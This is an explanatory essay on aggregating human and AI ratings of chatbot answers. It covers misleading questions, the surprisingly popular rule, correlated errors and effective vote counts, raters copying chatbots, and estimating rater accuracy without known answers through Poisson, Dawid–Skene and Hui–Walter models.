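### Confidence follows the crowd

Many experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat suggest that people don't reliably feel less sure of themselves on misleading questions. A company therefore may not be able to correct for such questions by asking raters how confident they are and discounting the doubtful votes.

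*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brought together 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence. The tasks included general knowledge, comparing the lengths of lines, remembering words and predicting what other people would say. One question was whether Toronto or Venice lies further north (Venice does). People were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people got right, but the reverse was true on misleading questions. This reversal appeared in all 16 experiments, although in two of the memory experiments the words chosen to mislead people fooled slightly fewer than half of them.

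Koriat's explanation is that people base their confidence on how consistently the clues that come to mind support one answer. Someone deciding whether Toronto or Venice is farther north may think of Canadian winters and Italian summers, and both clues point to Toronto. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so a person's confidence indicates how many others would choose the same answer. It indicates accuracy only when the shared clues point to the correct answer.

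*When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015) reports two experiments in which discussion made people less accurate and more confident on questions that most of them got wrong. In the first, eighty students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, alone and then in pairs. On eight comparisons chosen because they misled people, individuals were right 33% of the time but put their chance of being right at 72% on average. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to these comparisons, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. The second experiment, with true-or-false questions about geography, produced the same pattern. In both experiments, discussion improved accuracy on the questions that most people got right.

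This counts against Dietrich and Spiekermann's view that deliberation can help groups improve. Deliberation may still work where people can prove a point to one another. Koriat cites research on reasoning problems in which groups tended to adopt the correct answer whenever one member had it, even if that member was less confident than the others. A rater can settle a disagreement about 83 times 97 by working it out in front of a colleague, but probably can't settle one about how far north Venice is from memory alone.

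Koriat deliberately picked many of the misleading questions, so the experiments don't show how common such questions are. When he drew questions at random about which of two European countries was larger in population or area, people were right nearly 80% of the time. He also says it is hard to compile a long list of questions that most people get wrong. This is encouraging for crowds that judge everyday facts, but less so for crowds that judge AI answers, because a wrong AI answer may sound right to most people.

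### A test with 1,200 claims

The best direct comparison of individuals and crowds here is in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 376 people online judged 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. They had 20 seconds per claim to mark the probability that it was true by clicking on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone judged every claim, which produced 451,200 ratings.

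| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | about 62% |
| Majority vote, 10 or more ratings per claim | approaching 70% |
| Average of 10 ratings | about 73% |
| Average of 100 ratings | about 75% |
| Average of 50 or more ratings on the log-odds scale | about 77% |
| The same, after correcting each person's ratings individually | about 82% |

Majority voting helped, but far less than Condorcet's formula predicts. With p = 0.62, a majority vote of 11 people should be right about 80% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 99%. If the majority's accuracy levels off near 70%, the limit in the competence-sensitive theorem implies that roughly three claims in ten were ones that most of these participants got wrong. This estimate is rough because a crowd needs many votes to settle claims on which individual accuracy is close to 50%.

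Probability ratings did better than votes because they also record how confident each rater is. Suppose six people give a claim a 40% chance of being true and a seventh gives it 99%. The group would reject the claim by majority vote, six to one, and also by average rating, which is 48%. The log-odds method instead averages the logarithms of the odds, so the 99% rating counts about eleven times as much as each 40% rating, in the opposite direction. The result corresponds to a probability of 58%, so the group accepts the claim.

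This method relies on confidence, which Koriat found to be a poor guide on misleading questions. But most claims in Stinson and colleagues' study did not mislead most people, so confidence could help overall even if it did harm on some of the others. Correcting for individual differences added about another five points. The researchers used 600 claims with known answers to learn how each person's ratings related to the truth, then tested the method on the other 600. Applying one correction to the whole group did not help. A statistical model that estimated each person's habits without any reference labels also reached about 83%, so even the best methods were wrong on about one claim in six.

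### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority who know the right answer can't win a majority vote, and they may be no more confident than everyone else. But they may know that most people will disagree with them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this knowledge to identify the right answer.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. McCoy said in an interview quoted by RetailWire that only about a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly.

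Each person gives their own answer and predicts the percentage of people who will say yes. The method then averages the predictions and picks whichever answer got more votes than predicted. People who say yes to the Philadelphia question expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania but expect to be outnumbered. As a result, the average prediction for yes is higher than the actual yes vote, and no is the "surprisingly popular" answer.

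Prelec and colleagues use a simple model to show why votes and confidence alone can't reveal when the majority is wrong. They compare two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, two-thirds of people say yes to each.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
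| Actual share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. People's predictions of the vote can separate them, because the model assumes people know how popular yes would be if it were true and if it were false. For Philadelphia, those figures are 95% and 67%. Nobody is certain whether yes is true, so everyone predicts a figure between the two. The actual vote is 67%, lower than anyone predicted, which shows that yes is false.

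For the method to work, those who know the answer must therefore also realise that others don't. If those who say yes predict 86%, as in the table, but those who say no expect fewer than about 29% to say yes because they think most people know about Harrisburg, the average prediction falls below the actual yes vote and the method picks Philadelphia.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. For an artwork worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals got it right only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each of them. The surprisingly popular rule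 compensated by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals, where nearly all the false statements named a state's largest city, but by only 14% on trivia. The trivia participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, so they are the closest match to paid raters of AI answers. Their average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, so there was seldom reason for the method to overturn the majority. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find the prediction task too hard may guess an even split, which pulls the result back towards the majority's answer. The researchers had chosen the trivia questions so that majorities in a pilot test were wrong on about half of them. If the final participants did about as badly, a 14% cut would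 still leave about 43% of the answers wrong.

The method can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 10% of raters believe the Moon landings were faked. The other 90% think that only 4% of people believe this, while the believers put the figure at 20%. The average prediction is 5.6%, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. The model's ideal respondents would not make this mistake, because they know how popular each answer would be if it were false, but real people often don't know how common a false belief is.

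Raters who want a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. No payment scheme helps if the evidence available to everyone is misleading, or if nobody in the crowd knows the answer. The second problem is more likely when an AI answer concerns a specialised subject.

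## Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters who never see one another's votes can still make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot falsely writes that astronauts could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. One rater approves the answer because it sounds fluent and confident. Another searches the web and finds a page that repeats the myth. A third learned the myth at school, and a fourth asks a chatbot that gives the same wrong reply. Whatever misled each of them is likely to mislead other raters too.

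Keeping raters apart is still worthwhile, though it removes only one source of shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

Raters may also make the same mistakes because they face the same situation. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students separately classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. When a quarter or more of the cells were cancerous, majorities missed fewer than individuals did. People who rate a chatbot that is nearly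 always right may likewise come to expect correct answers, and so approve the occasional wrong one.

### Shared mistakes and hard questions

Raters don't necessarily make the same mistakes on a hard question. If nobody knows whether an answer is right and everyone guesses, one rater's wrong guess doesn't make another's more likely, and the votes split about evenly. But raters who share a misconception tend to vote the same wrong way.

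Researchers usually measure correlation across many questions at once, which makes it hard to tell whether raters share a mistake or just find the same questions difficult. Errors cluster on the harder questions, so they look correlated even if the raters reasoned independently. A larger crowd can overcome difficulty as long as its members do better than chance, but it can't overcome a mistake that most of them share.

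### How many votes a crowd is worth

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes cast. The formula for it goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of one score σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two raters' errors. The variance of the total score of n raters has n terms of σ², one for each rater, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes, the form in which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to human preference votes:

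variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For m independent raters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A crowd's n votes are equivalent to n independent votes when the correlation ρ between them is zero, and to a single vote when ρ is one. For any ρ above zero, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ as the crowd grows.

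| Votes cast | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

At ρ = 0.2, therefore, no crowd is worth more than five votes, and the first ten raters already provide most of that.

These limits apply when many people judge the same answer. In Arena's data, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that correlation between votes on the same question barely affected how precisely models could be compared. Users type their own questions, so hardly any question gets two votes. The test would not detect a habit that voters bring to every question, such as a preference for long answers. Such a habit shifts the average vote, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that shift.

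### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of correct votes varies. Majority accuracy depends on how often that share falls below one half, which can differ greatly between two crowds with the same average accuracy and the same ρ.

| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easier questions | 95% on half of them | 85% on four-fifths of them |
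| Accuracy on the other questions | 55% | 35% |
| Average accuracy of one rater | 75% | 75% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Most votes the crowd can be worth | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. That estimate is too low for crowd A, whose errors are correlated only because some questions are harder than others, and too high for crowd B, whose majority gets one question in five wrong no matter how many people vote.

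The best way to count votes can also depend on how they are correlated. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a vote can keep failing on a fixed share of questions as the panel grows, even if every judge is better than chance. Suppose that 35% of raters approve any wrong answer. For 70% of correct answers, 90% of raters approve, but the other 30% mislead nearly everyone and only 10% approve. Each rater is then right about 65% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. A large panel's majority vote would reject 30% of the correct answers, yet someone who knew the pattern would make almost no mistakes, because 90% of raters reject an answer only when it is correct. Real raters are unlikely to follow such a regular pattern.

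### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

The most detailed measurement of the effective number of votes comes from a study of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the main dataset, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label served as the reference.

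The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges already provided the equivalent of 1.96, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%.

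Unanimous labels were also less reliable than expected. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how much disagreement to expect from independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of votes. If a panel splits much less often than its accuracy implies, even after researchers allow for easy questions and unequal skill, its members may be making the same mistakes. The paper also cites experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent, so someone who sees a unanimous vote may trust it too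 much.

Difficulty explains little of the shortfall in Kohli's data. The 94% estimate already allows for three levels of difficulty, defined by how much the human labellers disagreed. That adjustment accounted for 6.8% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if judges erred independently, and using ten levels accounted for 13.5%. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for an AI model, so difficulty may explain more of the correlation than these figures suggest.

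The result held on three more datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two AI answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes from nine judges | Majority accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
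| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the last three datasets, a company would have done better to use the best judge alone, but it would have needed reference labels to identify it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering the MNLI items slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered accuracy, to 69.2%.

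The reference label on the first three datasets is the answer most human labellers chose, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35.3% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench doesn't use these human labels.

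Kohli also reports that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the AI judges. The human figures are much weaker evidence because they come from simulated panels. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the overall distribution of human labels, then scored them against the majority label from the same 100 people. If 70 of those people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake becomes the reference label and the 30 who read it properly count as wrong. The simulation also treats labellers as interchangeable, so it can't detect whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. It shows how much people's labels varied on these items, but doesn't measure how independent their mistakes were.

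### From AI juries to human crowds

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models could find the truth by voting when nothing else could check the answer. They collected 125 votes per question, 25 from each of five openly available models. They tried majority voting, three kinds of weighted or confidence-based selection, and the surprisingly popular rule.

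None of these methods was consistently better than taking a single answer. Taking the majority of repeated answers raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% on factual yes-or-no questions, but lowered another's from 11.7% to 8.7% on expert-level questions, where guessing would be expected to score 50%. Every method did about as well as chance on questions about events after the models' training. Each test had only 35 to 100 questions, so the figures are uncertain, but a method that reliably corrected errors should have helped more consistently.

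To find out whether shared knowledge was the only cause of agreement, the researchers gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no choice was correct. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa already corrects for the agreement expected when two models both choose B often, so these pairs must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in the string.

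People who know nothing about a subject could do something similar. They may all respond to an answer's length, tone or layout, and agree for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. The logic of the AI experiments therefore applies to people, but their errors may not be correlated to the same degree, because AI models learn from overlapping data while people differ in education and experience. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues state that this diversity makes human crowds independent enough, but they don't test that claim.

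In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research that Spiro cites put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the 0.77 comes from surprising events that make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the comparison is fair only if the human studies measured errors in the same way. Even the human range would limit a crowd of any size to the equivalent of about three to ten independent votes. In the 1,200-claim experiment by Stinson and colleagues, majority accuracy levelled off near 70%, which also suggests that people share many of the same errors.

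### Raters who ask a chatbot

Human raters lose much of their advantage in diversity if they take their verdicts from the same AI. One contractor told Cox that people training OpenAI's models use AI "all the time", and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. The rules forbid it, but it is hard to detect. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI-detection software, which is unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion.

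Cox's evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and internal documents, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. It also doesn't show how often a chatbot chose the verdict, which would directly make raters' votes more alike, and how often it only helped write the comments, which wouldn't.

Experiments show that AI advice can strongly affect people who would otherwise admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

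In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. When nothing was at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with access. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI. People with AI gave fewer correct answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to people who would otherwise have declined.

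Paying people ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14% and the share of questions people declined to answer from 1% to 7%. People without AI still declined far more often. A company that pays its raters for accuracy can therefore expect some improvement, but not judgments as independent as those people make without AI.

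In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the participants answered questions instead of rating answers, and the AI was wrong by design. The researchers note that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when AI advice is usually right. They also didn't measure how often two people made the same mistake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, finding that talking to a chatbot made people's choices converge, though most of the experts it surveyed had predicted otherwise.

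Copying can make a crowd's majority vote less accurate even when it makes individual raters more accurate. Suppose 101 raters are independent and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If 40 of them start copying a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the average rater's accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, but the majority's falls to about 80%. When the chatbot is wrong, all 40 copiers are wrong, and the other 61 raters almost never outvote them. In a large crowd of this kind, copying by about 29% of raters is enough to pull the majority's accuracy down to the chatbot's.

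Using different chatbots would help less than it seems if their errors are as correlated as Spiro found. Spiro also looked for AI influence on crowd forecasts at Metaculus, a forecasting website, by comparing those made before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After Spiro accounted for forecasts moving toward the truth, no clear effect remained. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and it covered skilled forecasters in the first months after the launch. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't influence people paid to rate answers in 2026.

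### Making errors less alike

One remedy is to recruit a more varied crowd. If this reduced ρ from 0.2 to 0.1, the ceiling would rise from five effective votes to ten. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation among the nine AI judges would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5 and close roughly half the accuracy gap.

However, recruiters can't assume that visible differences between raters will have this effect. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number fell to 1.93, partly because the best judges failed on the same hard items. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found a clearer benefit from variety. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every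 individual judge. For human raters, the useful differences are in what they know and how they check an answer, since people from ten countries may still make the same mistake if they all read the same web page.

Repeated ratings from the same judge are a poor substitute for independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured repeated ratings by single AI models and found that even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.04 to 3.13 independent ratings, depending on the model and instructions.

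Companies can also give raters separate evidence. One rater might check a chatbot's claim against a textbook, another might look up the original data and a third might repeat a calculation. Companies can count the AI's answer as a single vote, without showing it to the raters before they vote. In the example above, discarding the 40 copied votes and keeping the 61 independent raters would raise majority accuracy from about 80% to more than 99.9%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that pooling independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. Independence is hard to enforce in practice because raters can consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

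When raters share an error because of how the rating task is set up, changing the task can help. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images, and the researchers varied how often they appeared in the images that came with feedback. Raters missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images contained them. Asking raters for probabilities also reduced misses, and using images with known labels to correct the crowd's average brought a further substantial improvement. Similarly, a company with a highly accurate chatbot could include more wrong answers in its raters' practice questions.

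Another option is to keep the same raters and account for their correlations when counting votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnetism, to estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. The model learns this from the votes and needs no reference labels. Compared with simple majority voting by six AI judges, it raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on whether a passage was relevant to a question, from 69% to 79% on whether a comment was toxic, and from 60% to 68% on whether a summary was correct. Weighting the judges while treating them as independent gained only one to three points, so most of the improvement came from modelling their dependence.

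Kohli obtained much smaller gains. The best stable method closed only about 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even though some methods used reference labels to set the weights. But the stable methods don't model correlations between judges. A method that did model them closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, then did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Together, the two studies suggest that modelling correlations can close a useful part of the gap, but that estimates of the correlations are fragile.

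Shared errors would be harder to estimate for a human crowd. Six judges form 15 pairs, and Balasubramanian and colleagues could observe them on between 1,000 and 3,000 items. A hundred raters form 4,950 pairs, most of which may never judge the same answer. When a company has to infer raters' accuracy from their agreement, shared errors also make them seem more accurate than they are.

When all raters make the same mistake, no method of counting their votes can recover the right answer. As Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out, a unanimous vote for a wrong answer looks just like one for a right answer. Telling them apart requires information from outside the vote, such as a calculation, a reliable source or the raters' record on questions with known answers.

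## Measuring rater accuracy when the right answers are unknown

A company can rely on the majority vote of a large, independent crowd if its raters are right more often than wrong. To check this, it would have to compare their verdicts with the right answers, and if it had those it would not need the vote. Scoring raters against the majority's verdict doesn't solve the problem, because the majority's accuracy depends on the raters' accuracy, which is still unknown. When a misleading question fools most raters, this scoring would reward them and penalize the raters who answered correctly.

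### Choosing an expert without being one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with what they know about the subject, but novices have no opinions on the subject, or none they trust. A company is in the novice's position when two raters disagree about a drug interaction and nobody on its staff knows pharmacology.

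Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, signs of bias and track records. A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as evidence but warns that a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are. Signs of bias are often easier to find. In a review Goldman cites, 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. This gives a novice reason to be warier of the company-funded studies, but the novice still doesn't know how often either group is right.

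Goldman argues that a second believer adds evidence for a claim only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes therefore add nothing. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle holds for followers who would copy the guru whether or not the guru is right, but people who choose a guru for a good record may add some evidence by their choice.

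Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. But to use it, the novice must know which of the expert's past claims were right, and those claims are about a subject the novice doesn't understand. The same problem arises with raters, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the votes alone.

### What agreement reveals

Even without any right answers, a company can see how often its raters agree. If two raters make independent errors and each is right with probability p, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

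a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = ½ ± ½√(2a − 1).

If the two raters agree on 68% of answers, the square root is 0.6 and p is either 80% or 20%. More data cannot settle which, because raters who are right 20% of the time vote exactly as raters who are right 80% of the time would if every right answer were reversed. A company that reports 80% has assumed that its raters do better than chance. This is often reasonable, since raters who knew nothing would still be right 50% of the time, but the company was trying to find out whether its raters were accurate in the first place.

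In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace inferred judges' accuracy from how much they agreed. If a court of 1,001 judges splits 501 to 500, each judge's probability of being right must be barely above one half, because a much higher probability would make such a close vote very unlikely. If the judges are unanimous, that probability is close to 1, provided that they don't all share the same passions or prejudices.

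Agreement is also an imprecise measure of accuracy for raters near the threshold. Two raters with 55% accuracy agree 50.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected if both guess. If they judge the same 10,000 answers, the margin of error on their agreement is about one percentage point, so their accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to about 59%. If the company knew the right answers to those questions, it could place each rater's accuracy between about 54% and 56%. A larger group of raters provides more pairs to compare, which narrows the range.

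### Poisson's jurors

The French mathematician Poisson applied this kind of reasoning to court records in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837). Before 1831, a French jury of twelve could convict with seven votes. Juries convicted 61% of all defendants, and convicted 7% of all defendants by seven votes to five. Poisson's model has two unknowns, the probability that a juror is right and the probability that a defendant is guilty, so these two percentages are enough to estimate both.

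The conviction rates fit a model in which jurors are right about 75% of the time and about 64% of defendants are guilty. They fit equally well if jurors are right 25% of the time and 36% of defendants are guilty. Few people would believe the second solution, but they would reject it because of what they already think about jurors, since both solutions give the same conviction rates.

Oscar Sheynin, who translated the book, notes that Poisson never mentions dependence between jurors' decisions. Twelve people who hear the same lying witness may all be misled, yet in Poisson's model their agreement would count as evidence of accuracy. Sheynin also notes that Poisson replaced guilt and innocence with whether a person should be convicted or acquitted. This reading of the 75% is easier to defend, because votes can at most show how consistently jurors recognised a case that looked strong enough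 to convict.

According to Kaye's *Mathematical Models and Legal Realities* (1980), the statisticians Gelfand and Solomon later applied a refined version of the model to American verdicts from the 1950s. They estimated that the probability that a defendant before a jury was guilty was between 66% and 76%.

### Three raters of unequal accuracy

Two raters who differ in accuracy provide one agreement rate for two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three raters provide three agreement rates for three unknowns. The algebra is easier if d stands for 2p − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. For raters with independent errors who judge correct and wrong answers equally well, the agreement between any two satisfies

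2a − 1 = d₁ × d₂.

If raters A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's value: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's value is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, B's is 0.6 and C's is 0.4, so the raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If it is −0.8, they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

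A single choice of sign determines all three accuracies, so a company doesn't need to assume that every rater beats chance. If it has good reason to believe that A does, it can use the agreement rates to work out whether B and C do too.

### The Dawid–Skene procedure

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with the more general problem of errors in patient records, where the true response may be unavailable. Its method, which many crowdsourcing projects still use, estimates the raters' error rates and the right answers together. When raters approve or reject AI answers, the method works as follows.

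1. Guess whether each AI answer is correct, usually by taking the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as reference labels. Calculate each rater's hit rate and false approval rate, and the share of answers that are correct.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, given who approved it and who rejected it.
4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities. An answer that is 70% likely to be correct now counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of a wrong one.
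5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a widely available program, calls step 3 the E-step, for "expectation", and step 4 the M-step, for "maximization". Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable under the model as before. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

For example, if half the AI answers are correct, the three raters above will on average all agree on 510 of 1,000 answers. A will be the lone dissenter on 110, B on 150 and C on 230. The table gives each rater one accuracy figure, instead of separate hit and false approval rates, to keep the arithmetic short.

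| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| Estimate after one further round | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Scoring raters against the majority makes B and C look better than they are, partly because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. The procedure corrects this by giving A's vote more weight. When A alone disagrees with B and C, majority voting counts A as wrong. The procedure puts the chance that A is right at 30% after the first round and 49% at the end.

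It reaches these figures because it starts from the majority vote. If it started from the opposite, it would end with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which make the observed votes exactly as probable as these figures do. Starting from the majority vote therefore builds in the assumption that raters beat chance, which a user of the software may not notice.

### Two raters and two groups of answers

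In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough to estimate accuracy if they judge two groups of cases that differ in how common the condition is. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives a modern version. There are six unknowns: a hit rate and a false approval rate for each rater, and the share of correct answers in each group. Each group provides three observable figures, how often each rater approves and how often both do, so the two groups give six equations.

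For a rater with hit rate h and false approval rate f, and a group in which a share c of the answers is correct, the approval rate is f + (h − f) × c. Both raters approve the same answer more often than chance would predict, and the excess equals (h₁ − f₁) × (h₂ − f₂) × c × (1 − c). Two raters, X and Y, might judge answers from a strong and a weak chatbot and produce these figures:

| | Strong chatbot | Weak chatbot |
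|---|---|---|
| X approves | 78% | 54% |
| Y approves | 68% | 44% |
| Both approve | 58.8% | 32.4% |

Exactly two solutions fit.

| | Solution | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Strong chatbot's answers that are correct | 80% | 20% |
| Weak chatbot's answers that are correct | 40% | 60% |
| X's hit rate and false approval rate | 90% and 30% | 30% and 90% |
| Y's hit rate and false approval rate | 80% and 20% | 20% and 80% |

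In the mirror image, the raters prefer wrong answers and the "strong" chatbot is the worse one. Hanada and Futami rule this out with an assumption they call label orientation, for example that a particular annotator gives a positive label more often when the correct label is positive than when it is negative.

The method also requires each rater's hit rate and false approval rate to stay the same across both groups. This is doubtful for AI answers, because a strong chatbot's mistakes may be harder to spot. If X and Y approved 50% and 40% of the strong chatbot's wrong answers, instead of 30% and 20%, the method would put that chatbot's accuracy at 92% instead of the true 80%. Raters may also change their habits when errors become rarer, as Epping and colleagues found with images of blood cells.

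### When raters agree because they share an error

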